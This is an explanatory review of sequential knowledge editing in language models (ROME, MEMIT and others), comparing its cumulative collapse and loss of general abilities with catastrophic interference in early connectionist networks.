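# Cumulative Model Editing and Catastrophic Interference

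## What are knowledge edits and catastrophic interference?

Knowledge editing is a set of techniques for changing single facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A knowledge edit directly changes those weights, or a memory attached to the model, to alter a specific fact. Developers want to edit models because facts go out of date, models get some facts wrong to begin with, and retraining a large model is expensive.

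As edits accumulate, a model can lose earlier edits, facts that nobody meant to change, and some of its general abilities. Psychologists saw a similar loss in much smaller neural networks in the late 1980s and named it catastrophic interference.

### One edit, step by step

Editing researchers write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object: the Space Needle (subject) is located in (relation) Seattle (object). GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, gets this fact right. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to show how an editor can replace Seattle with Paris.

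The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, and a feed-forward network then works on that vector alone. The network's first stage produces a new vector, the key. Its second stage multiplies the key by a matrix of weights to produce another vector, the value, which the layer adds to the token's vector. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.) On this view, the second matrix works as a memory that returns the value stored for a key. When the model reaches the last token of "Space Needle", the feed-forward network in a middle layer produces a key that stands for the Space Needle and returns a value that carries facts about it, including its location in Seattle. Attention in the higher layers copies that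 information to the end of the prompt, where the model picks its next word.

The evidence for this view comes from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements and scrambled the subject's name with random noise, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored single internal states from the undisturbed run to see which ones raised that probability again. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. The feed-forward networks accounted for most of the effect at that token, with up to 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention.

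Their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), writes one fact into one such layer. It first finds the key by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and averaging the vectors that reach the second matrix. Next it searches for a new value, a vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer returned it at that token. The search penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", since the edit should change only the building's city. The weights change only in the last step, when ROME calculates a change to the matrix that makes the layer return exactly the new value for that key, while altering its output for other keys as little as possible. ROME represents those other keys only in aggregate, through the preservation covariance, a table of statistics computed from keys sampled on Wikipedia text.

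Even when an edit is designed to change other outputs as little as possible, a key that resembles the Space Needle's key picks up part of the change, and that part tends to be larger the more similar the two keys are (their key overlap). Any unintended change to other facts, abilities or behaviors is collateral damage. For example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that Pierre Curie's field became medicine. After an edit with MEND, an older method in which a second network predicts the weight changes, the model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. After the same edit with ROME, the model still described Millikan as an astronomer, the same wrong answer it gave before the edit.

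A ROME edit also works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. ROME's inventors offered it as a tool for studying how models store facts and did not intend it for maintaining a model at scale.

### From one edit to thousands

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the follow-up method, MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact (say, that Michael Jordan now plays baseball), MEMIT computes a target vector for the last token of "Michael Jordan" at layer 8. The residual is the difference between this target and the model's current vector. MEMIT changes layer 3 to close about a sixth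 of that gap, then runs the model again because the later layers now receive different inputs. It changes layer 4 to close about a fifth of what remains, and continues in this way through layer 8.

The facts edited in a layer share the same weights. ROME makes its one key return its new value exactly, whereas MEMIT finds the best overall fit to all the new and old key-value pairs, with a setting for how heavily the old ones count. The requested edits must not contradict each other. For example, one update cannot change Michael Jordan's sport to both baseball and soccer.

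How an editor applies edits matters as much as the choice of editor. In single editing, researchers change one fact, test the model and restore the original weights before trying the next, so even a score averaged over thousands of edits doesn't measure the effects of accumulated edits. Batch editing inserts many facts in one joint update. Sequential editing applies edits one after another, singly or in batches, without restoring the original weights. Of the three, sequential editing is closest to what a deployed model would undergo, because facts change at different times. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) call it lifelong editing in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*.

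In the MEMIT experiments, Meng and colleagues edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J. After MEMIT made all the edits in one joint update, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. After ROME made the same edits one by one, the model gave the new answer 21.0% of the time, below its score of 26.4% before editing. Because both the editor and the way the edits were applied differed, this comparison alone does not establish that sequential editing caused the poor result. But when Jung and colleagues tested MEMIT sequentially, its success rate on the edited facts was zero on all three of their datasets.

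### How researchers score an edit

Efficacy, which some papers call reliability, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. Generalization (or generality) is the same share for rephrased prompts, such as "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?" Locality (or specificity) is how well an edit leaves answers to unrelated prompts unchanged. For example, the model should still answer that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. Some researchers also track fluency, because a damaged model may repeat "baseball" over and over.

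Papers that report specificity, or locality, may measure different things. On one common test, Meng and colleagues compute specificity as the share of unrelated facts that the model gets right, and the unedited GPT-J scores only 27.0% because it does not know the rest. Jung and colleagues compare each answer with the one the same model gave before the edit, right or wrong, so an unedited model always scores 100%. A score of 27% therefore means little or no damage by the first measure and severe damage by the second.

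Researchers mostly test knowledge edits on two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a question-answering dataset from 2017 from which editing researchers draw true facts. The ROME experiments used 10,000 of its records, each with a fact, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they found zsRE too easy. Its 21,919 records contain false statements that a model rates as improbable before the edit, so an editing method gets no credit for an answer the model was already likely to give. Most records also include about ten "neighborhood" prompts on similar subjects for which the old answer is still true, such as other things that are in Seattle. CounterFact's main efficacy score is more lenient than zsRE's because it requires only that the new object become more probable than the old one, while zsRE requires the new answer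 to be the model's most probable answer.

Neighborhood prompts greatly affect what a test can detect. The ROME comparison included plain fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on the new fact alone. On GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning lowered zsRE specificity only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but it cut the CounterFact neighborhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%. Damage falls mostly on close neighbors of the edited fact, and zsRE draws its unrelated facts from so wide a range that an edit seldom affects them. Claims of good locality based on zsRE alone therefore deserve little weight, although both datasets remain in standard use in 2026.

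### Interference, and when it is catastrophic

In memory research, interference occurs when learning one thing disturbs the memory of another. People who memorize a second list of word pairs recall the first list less well, but they usually remember much of it. In catastrophic interference, also known as catastrophic forgetting, new learning abruptly erases nearly all of the old. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen coined the term in 1989, after a small network that had learned to add one to single digits stopped getting those sums right while learning to add two. Connectionism, an approach in cognitive science, models the mind with networks of simple units like theirs, so the failure counted against such networks as models of human memory.

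Catastrophic interference stems from the stability-plasticity dilemma. A learning system has to be plastic enough to take in new material and stable enough to keep the old, but increasing plasticity tends to reduce stability, and vice versa. A lookup table is perfectly stable because adding an entry leaves the others unchanged, but it can't answer a question that nobody entered. A network that stores everything in the same weights can often answer questions it wasn't trained on, because similar inputs use the same weights. This sharing also means that learning about one input shifts the network's response to others.

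Generalization and locality pose the same dilemma for a single fact. The edit has to carry over to paraphrases of the edited prompt without changing the model's answers about Kobe Bryant. An editor can get perfect locality by doing nothing, and some come close to that. GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate codebook and leaves the model's weights alone, had 100% locality on zsRE in tests by Jung and colleagues. Its success rate on the edited facts was 28.5%, practically the same as the unedited model's.

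Editing researchers already use the older term "catastrophic forgetting". Jung and colleagues apply it to new edits that interfere with earlier knowledge, and use "model collapse" for the decline of the model's original abilities. But a shared name is weak evidence of a shared cause, and the networks studied in 1989 had no training comparable to a language model's before they were given new material.

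### What a specification requires

An edited model can lose trained behaviors as well as facts. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, report that leading developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave, known as model specifications or model specs. Specification-relevant behavior is conduct that such a document requires.

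OpenAI's Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024, gives concrete cases, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how they fit together. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse, and neither the user nor the developer of an app can override that rule. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override, so it should not drift without one. The third case is the "chain of command", which ranks OpenAI's rules, developers' instructions and users' requests by authority to determine which the model should follow when they conflict. For example, a user who asks for a comic roast should generally get one, because the request outranks a low-level default against abusive language.

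In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own agency, and taking care. The cases above remain after the change. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command essentially unchanged, and noted a new section that requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown.

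Many editing experiments insert falsehoods on purpose, so an edited model's errors need to be distinguished from dishonesty. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the updated spec describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, a model that places the Space Needle in Paris after an edit is mistaken but not dishonest. It would be different if, after a thousand such edits, the model began to state guesses as certainties or help with requests it used to refuse.

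Behavior of this kind can be measured. OpenAI scored its own models against an earlier version of the Spec and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Since unedited models already fall short of full compliance, a fair test of editing compares a model's score after the edits with its score before them. It is less clear how an editing method would protect such behavior. A refusal has no subject, relation and object, and ROME uses samples of Wikipedia text to estimate which inputs to leave undisturbed. That text presumably contains few requests for help making bombs.

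Can a developer edit many facts in a model and have it still behave as its specification requires? And which of the remedies that researchers devised for the older networks, such as retraining on old items or keeping new items in a separate memory, help with knowledge edits?

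## What did the connectionist experiments find?

Psychologists measured forgetting in people long before anyone measured it in neural networks. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn a list pairing nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list pairing the same syllables with different adjectives. Psychologists call these lists A–B and A–C because the cue stays the same while the answer changes. Two competing answers for each cue make interference likely, but the volunteers forgot the A–B list only gradually as they practiced A–C.

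McCloskey and Cohen's adding network forgot far more abruptly.

### A network learns to add

The network consisted of units, which each hold a number (their activation) and pass it along weighted connections to other units. It had 28 input units, a hidden layer of 50 units, where the network formed its own code for each problem, and 24 output units. Every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, for a total of 2,600 weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network and described how it represented a sum. Each of the two digits had twelve input units, and the operation had four. A digit switched on three neighboring units, and consecutive digits shared two of them. The inputs for 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 therefore shared six of their seven active units, although the answers differ.

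The network learned by backpropagation. After each sum, this procedure compares the output with the correct answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The procedure does nothing to preserve sums that the network learned earlier.

McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 1 + 9, and 2 + 1 to 9 + 1) until every output unit came within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. They then trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts and kept testing the ones. An answer counted as correct if the output lay closer to the pattern for the right number than to the pattern for any other. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after a single pass through the twos and to 30% after two passes. Within five passes it was down to 20%, after five more it was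 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of the old sums right. Two sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, belong to both sets, and the network at first lost even these, although it was still practicing them. (The final figure of zero presumably leaves them out.)

When McCloskey and Cohen mixed all the single-digit sums together throughout training, the network learned every one. So some setting of the weights solves both the ones and the twos, but training on one set after the other did not lead to it.

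Hetherington and Seidenberg got nearly the same result. They gave each set 16 sums, so that none appeared in both, and averaged five runs. The number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. After 40 passes, the network still got 12.5% of the ones right. It also relearned the ones faster than it learned a new set of sums, so some trace of them had survived.

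McCloskey and Cohen also trained a network on a version of the Barnes and Underwood task, with an extra input pattern indicating which list was being tested. After the amount of A–C practice at which people still recalled about half of the A–B list, the network recalled almost none of it. When tested on the A–B list, its output tended to resemble the A–C answer. They tried more and fewer hidden units, different learning rates (the size of each weight change), longer training on the A–B list, freezing some of the connections, and different target values. None of these changes reduced the forgetting enough.

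### Items learned singly and in groups

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same weakness in a different kind of task. In a recognition test, people study some items and later judge whether a given item was among them. Ratcliff modeled this with networks that learn to reproduce their input as output after passing it through a hidden layer. Ratcliff trained the networks on items in sequence, then tested what they retained.

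Both small and large networks quickly forgot well-learned items, and adding hidden units did not help. A single learning trial with new material caused a significant loss, and the output for an old item was often a blend of old and new.

The larger networks forgot less when they learned items in groups (A and B together, then C and D together) than when they learned them one at a time, although the losses were still large. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, found a similar difference with ten random patterns of eight numbers each, averaging over 100 runs. After learning the patterns one by one, a network reproduced them less accurately than an untrained network would. When it learned five together and then the other five together, it forgot less, but still a good deal. Developers editing a model's knowledge have a similar choice,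 since they can apply edits one at a time or in batches.

Ratcliff's networks were also poor at distinguishing studied items from new ones. People get better at this as they study more, but the networks' ability either declined with learning or rose and fell irregularly. Ratcliff added output units meant to respond differently to old and new items, but these units became active for both.

### French's diagnosis

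Almost all the early remedies assume that overlap between a network's internal representations directly causes catastrophic forgetting. French (1991) argues for this explanation in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*.

Each input produces a pattern of activation across the hidden units, and the output layer receives only this pattern. In a standard network the patterns are distributed, meaning that many units help to represent each input and the same units help to represent other inputs. When the network learns something new, backpropagation makes large changes to the connections from strongly active hidden units and very small changes to those from nearly inactive ones. An old input that relies on the same active units then produces a different output, because its activation passes through the changed connections. The network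 has only one set of weights and keeps no copy of their earlier values.

French measures the overlap of two inputs by taking the smaller of their two activations at each hidden unit and averaging these values over all the units. In a network with four hidden units, if one input produces the pattern (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), their overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. Most of this overlap comes from the third unit, which is strongly active for both inputs, and most of the interference would arise in the connections leading from it. The patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have an overlap of zero, so the network can attach a new output to one of them without disturbing the output of the other, as long as the patterns do not change.

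A network's ability to generalize depends on the same overlap. In a demonstration that goes back to the psychologist David Rumelhart, a network learns facts about plants and animals, then learns that a sparrow is a bird while still practicing the older facts. It comes to represent the sparrow much as it represents the robin and the canary, so it gives the right answers about what a sparrow has and can do, without being taught them, wherever the robin and the canary agree. But if the network then practiced only that penguins cannot fly, the connections that let it answer correctly about robins would change too.

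The amount of damage also depends on how wrong the network is about the new item. French states in a workshop report, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, that forgetting is worst when high overlap in the hidden layer combines with a large output error. This fits how backpropagation works. If the network already gives the right output for a new item, there is no error to correct, so the weights don't change, however much the item overlaps with older ones.

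French's own experiment used a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations and then one more. When French tested one of the original eleven, the largest error at any output unit was almost always above 0.95, where 1 means the unit was fully on when it should have been off, or the reverse. The network needed an average of 330 training cycles to relearn the lost association, and the true average may be higher because French capped every run at 500 cycles. The best version with sparser hidden patterns, which overlapped less, needed 53.

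Researchers already knew that a distributed memory loses old items once it is full, an effect they called crosstalk. French pointed out that learning a single new item can make a backpropagation network lose everything it has stored, even when it is far from full. He called this "crosstalk with a vengeance". A network trained on an association 1,000 times forgot it just as quickly as one trained on it 100 times.

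Murre traced nearly all the interference in Ratcliff's first simulations to overlap in the hidden layer. This overlap also explains why items learned in groups suffer less interference. When a network learns several items together, backpropagation has to keep their hidden patterns distinct enough to give each the right output. It doesn't do this for items in different groups, so their patterns overlap more or less at random. According to Murre, two shared active units can be enough to erase an old pattern almost completely.

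A larger hidden layer does not reduce interference, because about half the units are active for any given pattern regardless of the layer's size. If each unit independently had a 50% chance of being active for each pattern, two patterns would share at least two active units 37% of the time in a layer of 5 units and 98% of the time in a layer of 20. When Murre enlarged the hidden layer from 5 to 20 units, recall became slightly worse.

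### Weight cliffs

A network's state can be pictured as a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight, or 2,600 for the adding network. Training on the ones moves the point to a place where the network gets the ones right. Training on the twos then moves it again, in a direction determined only by the errors on the twos. The sudden loss of performance on the ones suggested that weight space contains "weight cliffs", where even a small move destroys what the network has learned. People had roughly expected performance to change smoothly and slowly from place to place, so that a short move would do little harm. McCloskey and Cohen noted that others knew about interference in such networks but sometimes described it as mild or easy to avoid.

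The usual evidence for cliffs comes from Kolen and Pollack, who in 1990 studied a tiny network with nine weights. It learned XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They varied two of the starting weights between −10 and 10 in steps of 0.1 and recorded how long training took from each of the 40,000 combinations. A very small change in the starting weights could make the difference between learning XOR quickly and still not having learned it after 200 passes.

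Kolen and Pollack provide only indirect evidence about forgetting. They measured how long a network takes to learn from a given starting point, not how fast its old answers go wrong as the weights move, and one could vary sharply with the weights while the other varies fairly smoothly. The network's output also changes continuously with its weights, so a cliff can only be a very steep slope.

In Hetherington and Seidenberg's replication, the adding network's mean error on the ones sums rose from 0.038 to 0.734, about nineteenfold, after one pass through the twos. But the change in the weights during that pass may not have been small. The pass involved 16 sums at a learning rate of 0.25, which McCloskey and Cohen considered conservative. Hetherington and Seidenberg point out that a common rule of thumb would have given a rate of 0.036 for a network with 28 inputs, about a seventh of that.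 The experiments establish that old answers can vanish after very little training, but not that they can vanish after a very small change in the weights.

### Catastrophic remembering

In 1995 Sharkey and Sharkey described a failure that looks like the opposite of forgetting and called it catastrophic remembering. It affects networks that learn to reproduce their input, as Ratcliff's did. Such a network can be used to test whether an item is familiar. If the output closely matches the input, the item counts as old, and if the two differ greatly, it counts as new. But a network that learns enough patterns may end up copying any input. It then reproduces new patterns as accurately as those it was trained on, so every item counts as old.

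By one standard this network has done very well, because it has learned the general rule behind its examples and applies it correctly to new ones. But it can no longer distinguish the examples it has seen from new ones, even though no later learning erased that information. Some remedies for catastrophic interference can cause this problem, because training on a large, representative set of patterns, or repeatedly retraining on old ones, pushes a network toward copying every input. The problem is narrower than catastrophic interference, however. A network that adds digits cannot fail this way, because it cannot solve its task by copying the input.

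### From small networks to distributed memory in general

The basic result is well established for small backpropagation networks that start from random weights and learn one set of items after another without reviewing earlier sets. Several researchers found it independently, using sums, word pairs and random patterns.

McCloskey and Cohen, as well as Ratcliff, also raised the broader possibility that any memory that stores everything in one shared set of weights might have this limitation. The suggestion recalled Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof that perceptrons, an early kind of network, cannot compute certain functions. But that proof concerned what perceptrons can represent, whereas the experiments on forgetting were simulations. The adding network could represent all the sums, and it failed only when it learned them in the wrong order.

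Some distributed memories do not forget catastrophically. French describes one, Pentti Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory, which typically has a million storage locations and writes each item to about a thousand of them. Items share locations, so the memory is distributed, but any two items usually share few. New items do little harm to old ones until the memory holds somewhat fewer than 100,000 items. Beyond that point it starts to lose old items and can no longer store new ones properly. This is strong evidence that distributing a memory does not by itself cause catastrophic interference, and it fits French's view that heavy overlap causes it.

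Others blamed the way the networks learned. Chris Kortge argued in 1990 that the problem was backpropagation, not distributed networks as such. Hetherington and Seidenberg blamed the training schedule, since children learning arithmetic keep seeing problems with ones after they move on to other numbers. In their simulations, slight changes to the schedule gave very different results. Murre tried a similar schedule on random patterns and found that it helped much less than it had with arithmetic.

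French's claim that a network can forget less only by generalizing less is also less certain than the claim that overlap causes interference. He called the trade-off inevitable in 1991, but at the workshop the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky presented simulations in which some methods of reducing overlap greatly reduced interference and left generalization intact. Generalization suffered when a method narrowed the range of inputs to which each hidden unit responds. Whether there is a trade-off therefore seems to depend on the method.

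Something close to catastrophic interference may also occur in animals. In research by André Ferrara at the University of Liège, rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 seconds again. They took as long to relearn the 40-second interval as they had taken to learn the 8-second one, as if they had retained nothing from the first training. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. As in the networks, the interference seems to depend on whether the learning is sequential or mixed.

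Interference also depends on the material. Random patterns and arbitrary pairs have no regularities that a network could reuse, so each new item requires weight changes unrelated to the old ones. Interference was much weaker for structured material such as words, and Hetherington reported at the workshop that prior training on many items of the same type could virtually eliminate it.

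## What happens to a language model as edits accumulate?

When researchers apply hundreds of edits to the same language model, it loses earlier edits and, in many cases, nearly everything else. Hetherington's report that prior training can virtually eliminate interference gives some reason to expect a better result, because a language model has already trained on billions of words before anyone edits it.

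### Slow forgetting, then collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli's *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) was one of the first studies to follow this decline edit by edit. They drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J sequentially with each sample, one fact at a time. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit could contradict an earlier one. They compared ROME with MEND and with a constrained form of fine-tuning, which trains the same layer that ROME edits but limits how far any weight can move.

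As the edits accumulated, researchers checked whether each new edit worked and how many earlier edits the model retained. They also tested the model on four language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, recognizing paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting ungrammatical sentences.

With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first, but the neighborhood score fell steadily and the model slowly lost earlier edits. Gupta and colleagues call this phase gradual forgetting. The model then collapsed, after about 100 edits in one sample and about 1,000 in another. In this second phase, which they call catastrophic forgetting, new edits stopped working, nearly all the earlier ones disappeared, and scores on the four tasks dropped to zero. Given the prompt "The language used by people in Kentucky is", a collapsed GPT-J produced "Finnish" over and over.

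The other methods, MEND and fine-tuning, failed differently. Before 100 edits, MEND had erased all its earlier edits and the model could no longer do any of the tasks. Under fine-tuning, the model's task scores declined gradually. It kept learning new facts but retained only a handful of earlier ones at any time, much as McCloskey and Cohen's adding network learned to add twos but forgot how to add ones.

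Models edited with MEMIT lasted longest before collapsing. Gupta and colleagues also used this method to edit one fact at a time. New edits succeeded less often than with ROME, but the model lost only about a third as many of the earlier ones. GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits, and the smaller GPT2-XL after about 4,000. GPT-J kept its task scores until it collapsed, but GPT2-XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before its collapse.

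### Disabling edits

Gupta and colleagues traced each ROME collapse to a single edit. The distance between the edited layer's weights and the original ones grew slowly until one edit made it jump. Making that edit first on a fresh model ruined the model immediately. On average, such an edit moved the weights about 400 times as far as an ordinary one. They called these "disabling edits" and concluded that such edits were a fundamental limitation of ROME.

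The cause turned out to be an error in ROME's code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, compared the code with the formula that it was supposed to implement. ROME adds this change to the layer's matrix *W*:

Δ = (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*₀⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*k*)

Here *k* is the key, *v* is the new value and *C*₀ is the preservation covariance. The first bracket is the residual, and the denominator is a single number that scales the change so the layer returns exactly *v* for *k*.

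The formula uses the same vector *k* throughout, the average over prompts with random openings. The code instead computed the residual and one of the two keys in the denominator from the bare prompt, with no opening. If the two keys differ greatly, the denominator can come close to zero, and dividing by it makes the change to the weights enormous.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same error in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that broke the model and 9.60 for ordinary edits, while the numerators differed by a factor of about two. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. A single bad edit could raise GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 69 to 26,085. With consistent keys, the same edits never raised it above 71.

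Yang and colleagues also explained why the error ruined some edits but left most unharmed. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all the bad edits had a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token in a text has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in these models its key is very different from the keys of later tokens. Adding random text before the prompt moves the subject out of first position, which changes its key completely. Llama and Mistral models place a special marker before every text, so the subject never comes first. In Llama2-7b, only 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 records caused a collapse.

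Consistent keys prevented the damage but did not always make the edit work. Only 5% of the edits to facts that used to break GPT-2 XL succeeded on the bare prompt, because the editor had stored the new value under a key that the bare prompt does not produce. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the prompt, all of the edits succeeded.

In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues then made 5,000 edits to GPT-J with the original ROME code and with a corrected version, r-ROME. The scores are percentages on CounterFact.

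| Code and procedure | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, each edit alone | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 |
| Original, 5,000 edits in sequence | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 |
| Corrected, each edit alone | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 |
| Corrected, 5,000 edits in sequence | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 |

These scores only show which of two answers the model finds more probable, so a model that produced noise would score about 50%. By that standard, GPT-J produced little more than noise after being edited with the original code. The corrected code preserved the edits, but the neighborhood score still fell from 80.62% to 59.52%. The gap between the probabilities of the two answers shrank even more. When Gupta and colleagues made each edit alone, the correct answer about a neighboring subject was on average 26 percentage points more probable than the wrong one. After 5,000 edits in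 sequence, the difference was 0.16 points.

So ROME's sudden collapse on the GPT models was largely an artifact of its code. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that with the corrected version, task performance still declines, though more slowly, as edits accumulate. MEMIT's collapse also needs another explanation. The edit that triggered it did no such harm when applied first, so the collapse must have depended on the edits before it. Yang and colleagues studied only single edits and left this kind of cumulative collapse for later work.

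### Loss of general abilities

An editing method could preserve all its edits and still damage the model's ability to reason or hold a conversation. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested for this with eight tasks: arithmetic reasoning, inference between sentences, two kinds of question answering, dialogue, summarization, finding names in a text, and judging sentiment. They applied edits from zsRE to GPT-2 XL and to the 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2.

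The worst results came from KN (Knowledge Neurons), which identifies individual units linked to a fact and changes the weights attached to them. A single KN edit reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks. With ROME, scores fluctuated and trended downward over 10 edits to LLaMA-1 and 20 to GPT-2 XL. ROME's coding error probably explains little of this decline, because zsRE questions seldom begin with their subject.

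Gu and colleagues also used MEND and MEMIT to insert batches of facts, each in a single update. In most cases, the models' abilities declined more as the batch grew. Inserting facts together may keep them from interfering with one another, but it doesn't prevent damage to the rest of the model.

Gu and colleagues attribute the damage from repeated edits to the amount of change in the weights. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value. After 15 edits, 73% had. The damage grew along with the changes, which doesn't prove that the changes caused it. There is some experimental support, though, because the model kept more of its abilities on most tasks, at least over 20 edits, when they discarded the changes from each update that were smallest relative to the original weights.

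Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, extended the count to 1,000 edits on newer models, using facts from CounterFact. One of their tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after different numbers of sequential edits. PMET is a method related to MEMIT. A dash means they reported no score.

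| Editor and model | Unedited | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama2-7B | 45.9 | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| ROME, Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 61.5 | 38.6 | 0 | – | – |
| MEMIT, Llama2-7B | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET, Llama2-7B | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
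| PMET, Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND, Llama2-7B | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.7 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would earn about 25%. A score of zero means that the model no longer gives usable answers. Li and colleagues illustrate the decline with a school arithmetic problem whose answer is 366. After 10 ROME edits, Llama2-7B still worked through the problem correctly. After 50 edits, it wrote a readable but senseless solution and answered 9. After 100, it produced nothing meaningful. When Li and colleagues applied 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models responded to every prompt with an empty string or random characters, which the researchers call the muting effect.

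ROME's coding error is an unlikely cause of Llama2-7B's collapse. If 21 records in CounterFact can break this model, a random set of 100 would include at least one of them only about 9% of the time. The damage was probably cumulative. It was also fast, since most of it occurred between the 20th and the 100th edit, so GPT-J's gradual decline doesn't imply that other models will decline gradually. The clearest evidence against generalizing from one model to another comes from PMET, which left Llama2-7B almost unharmed after 1,000 edits but Mistral-7B useless after 20.

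Li and colleagues also tested whether larger models withstand editing better, using six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights. ROME damaged the larger models more slowly, but size made no clear difference with MEMIT. They also conclude that instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, decline more slowly than base models, but their MMLU scores support this only in part. After 100 ROME edits, the instruction-tuned Mistral scored 18.8% and the base model zero, but after 100 MEMIT edits, the instruction-tuned model scored zero and the base model 24.6%.

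### How standard tests overstate success

Gupta and colleagues noticed early on that a model can pass a test of an edit without using the new fact in its ordinary writing. They inserted zsRE facts in question form, then asked GPT2-XL to complete statements instead. About 70% of the edits that had succeeded in question form failed on the statements. For example, the edited model gave 1904 as Martha Neumark's birth year when asked directly, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

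In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues examined how researchers score edits. They built a dataset, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three question-answering collections and used edits to correct a model's wrong answers. One question is whom Grete Stern married, and the correct answer is Horacio Coppola.

The name "Horacio Coppola" takes several tokens. The usual test uses teacher forcing, in which the model predicts one token at a time and the tester supplies the correct token after each prediction, even if the model was wrong. A model that starts with the wrong first name can therefore still earn credit for "Coppola". The test also ends once the model has produced as many tokens as the correct answer contains, so the tester never sees what the model would have written next.

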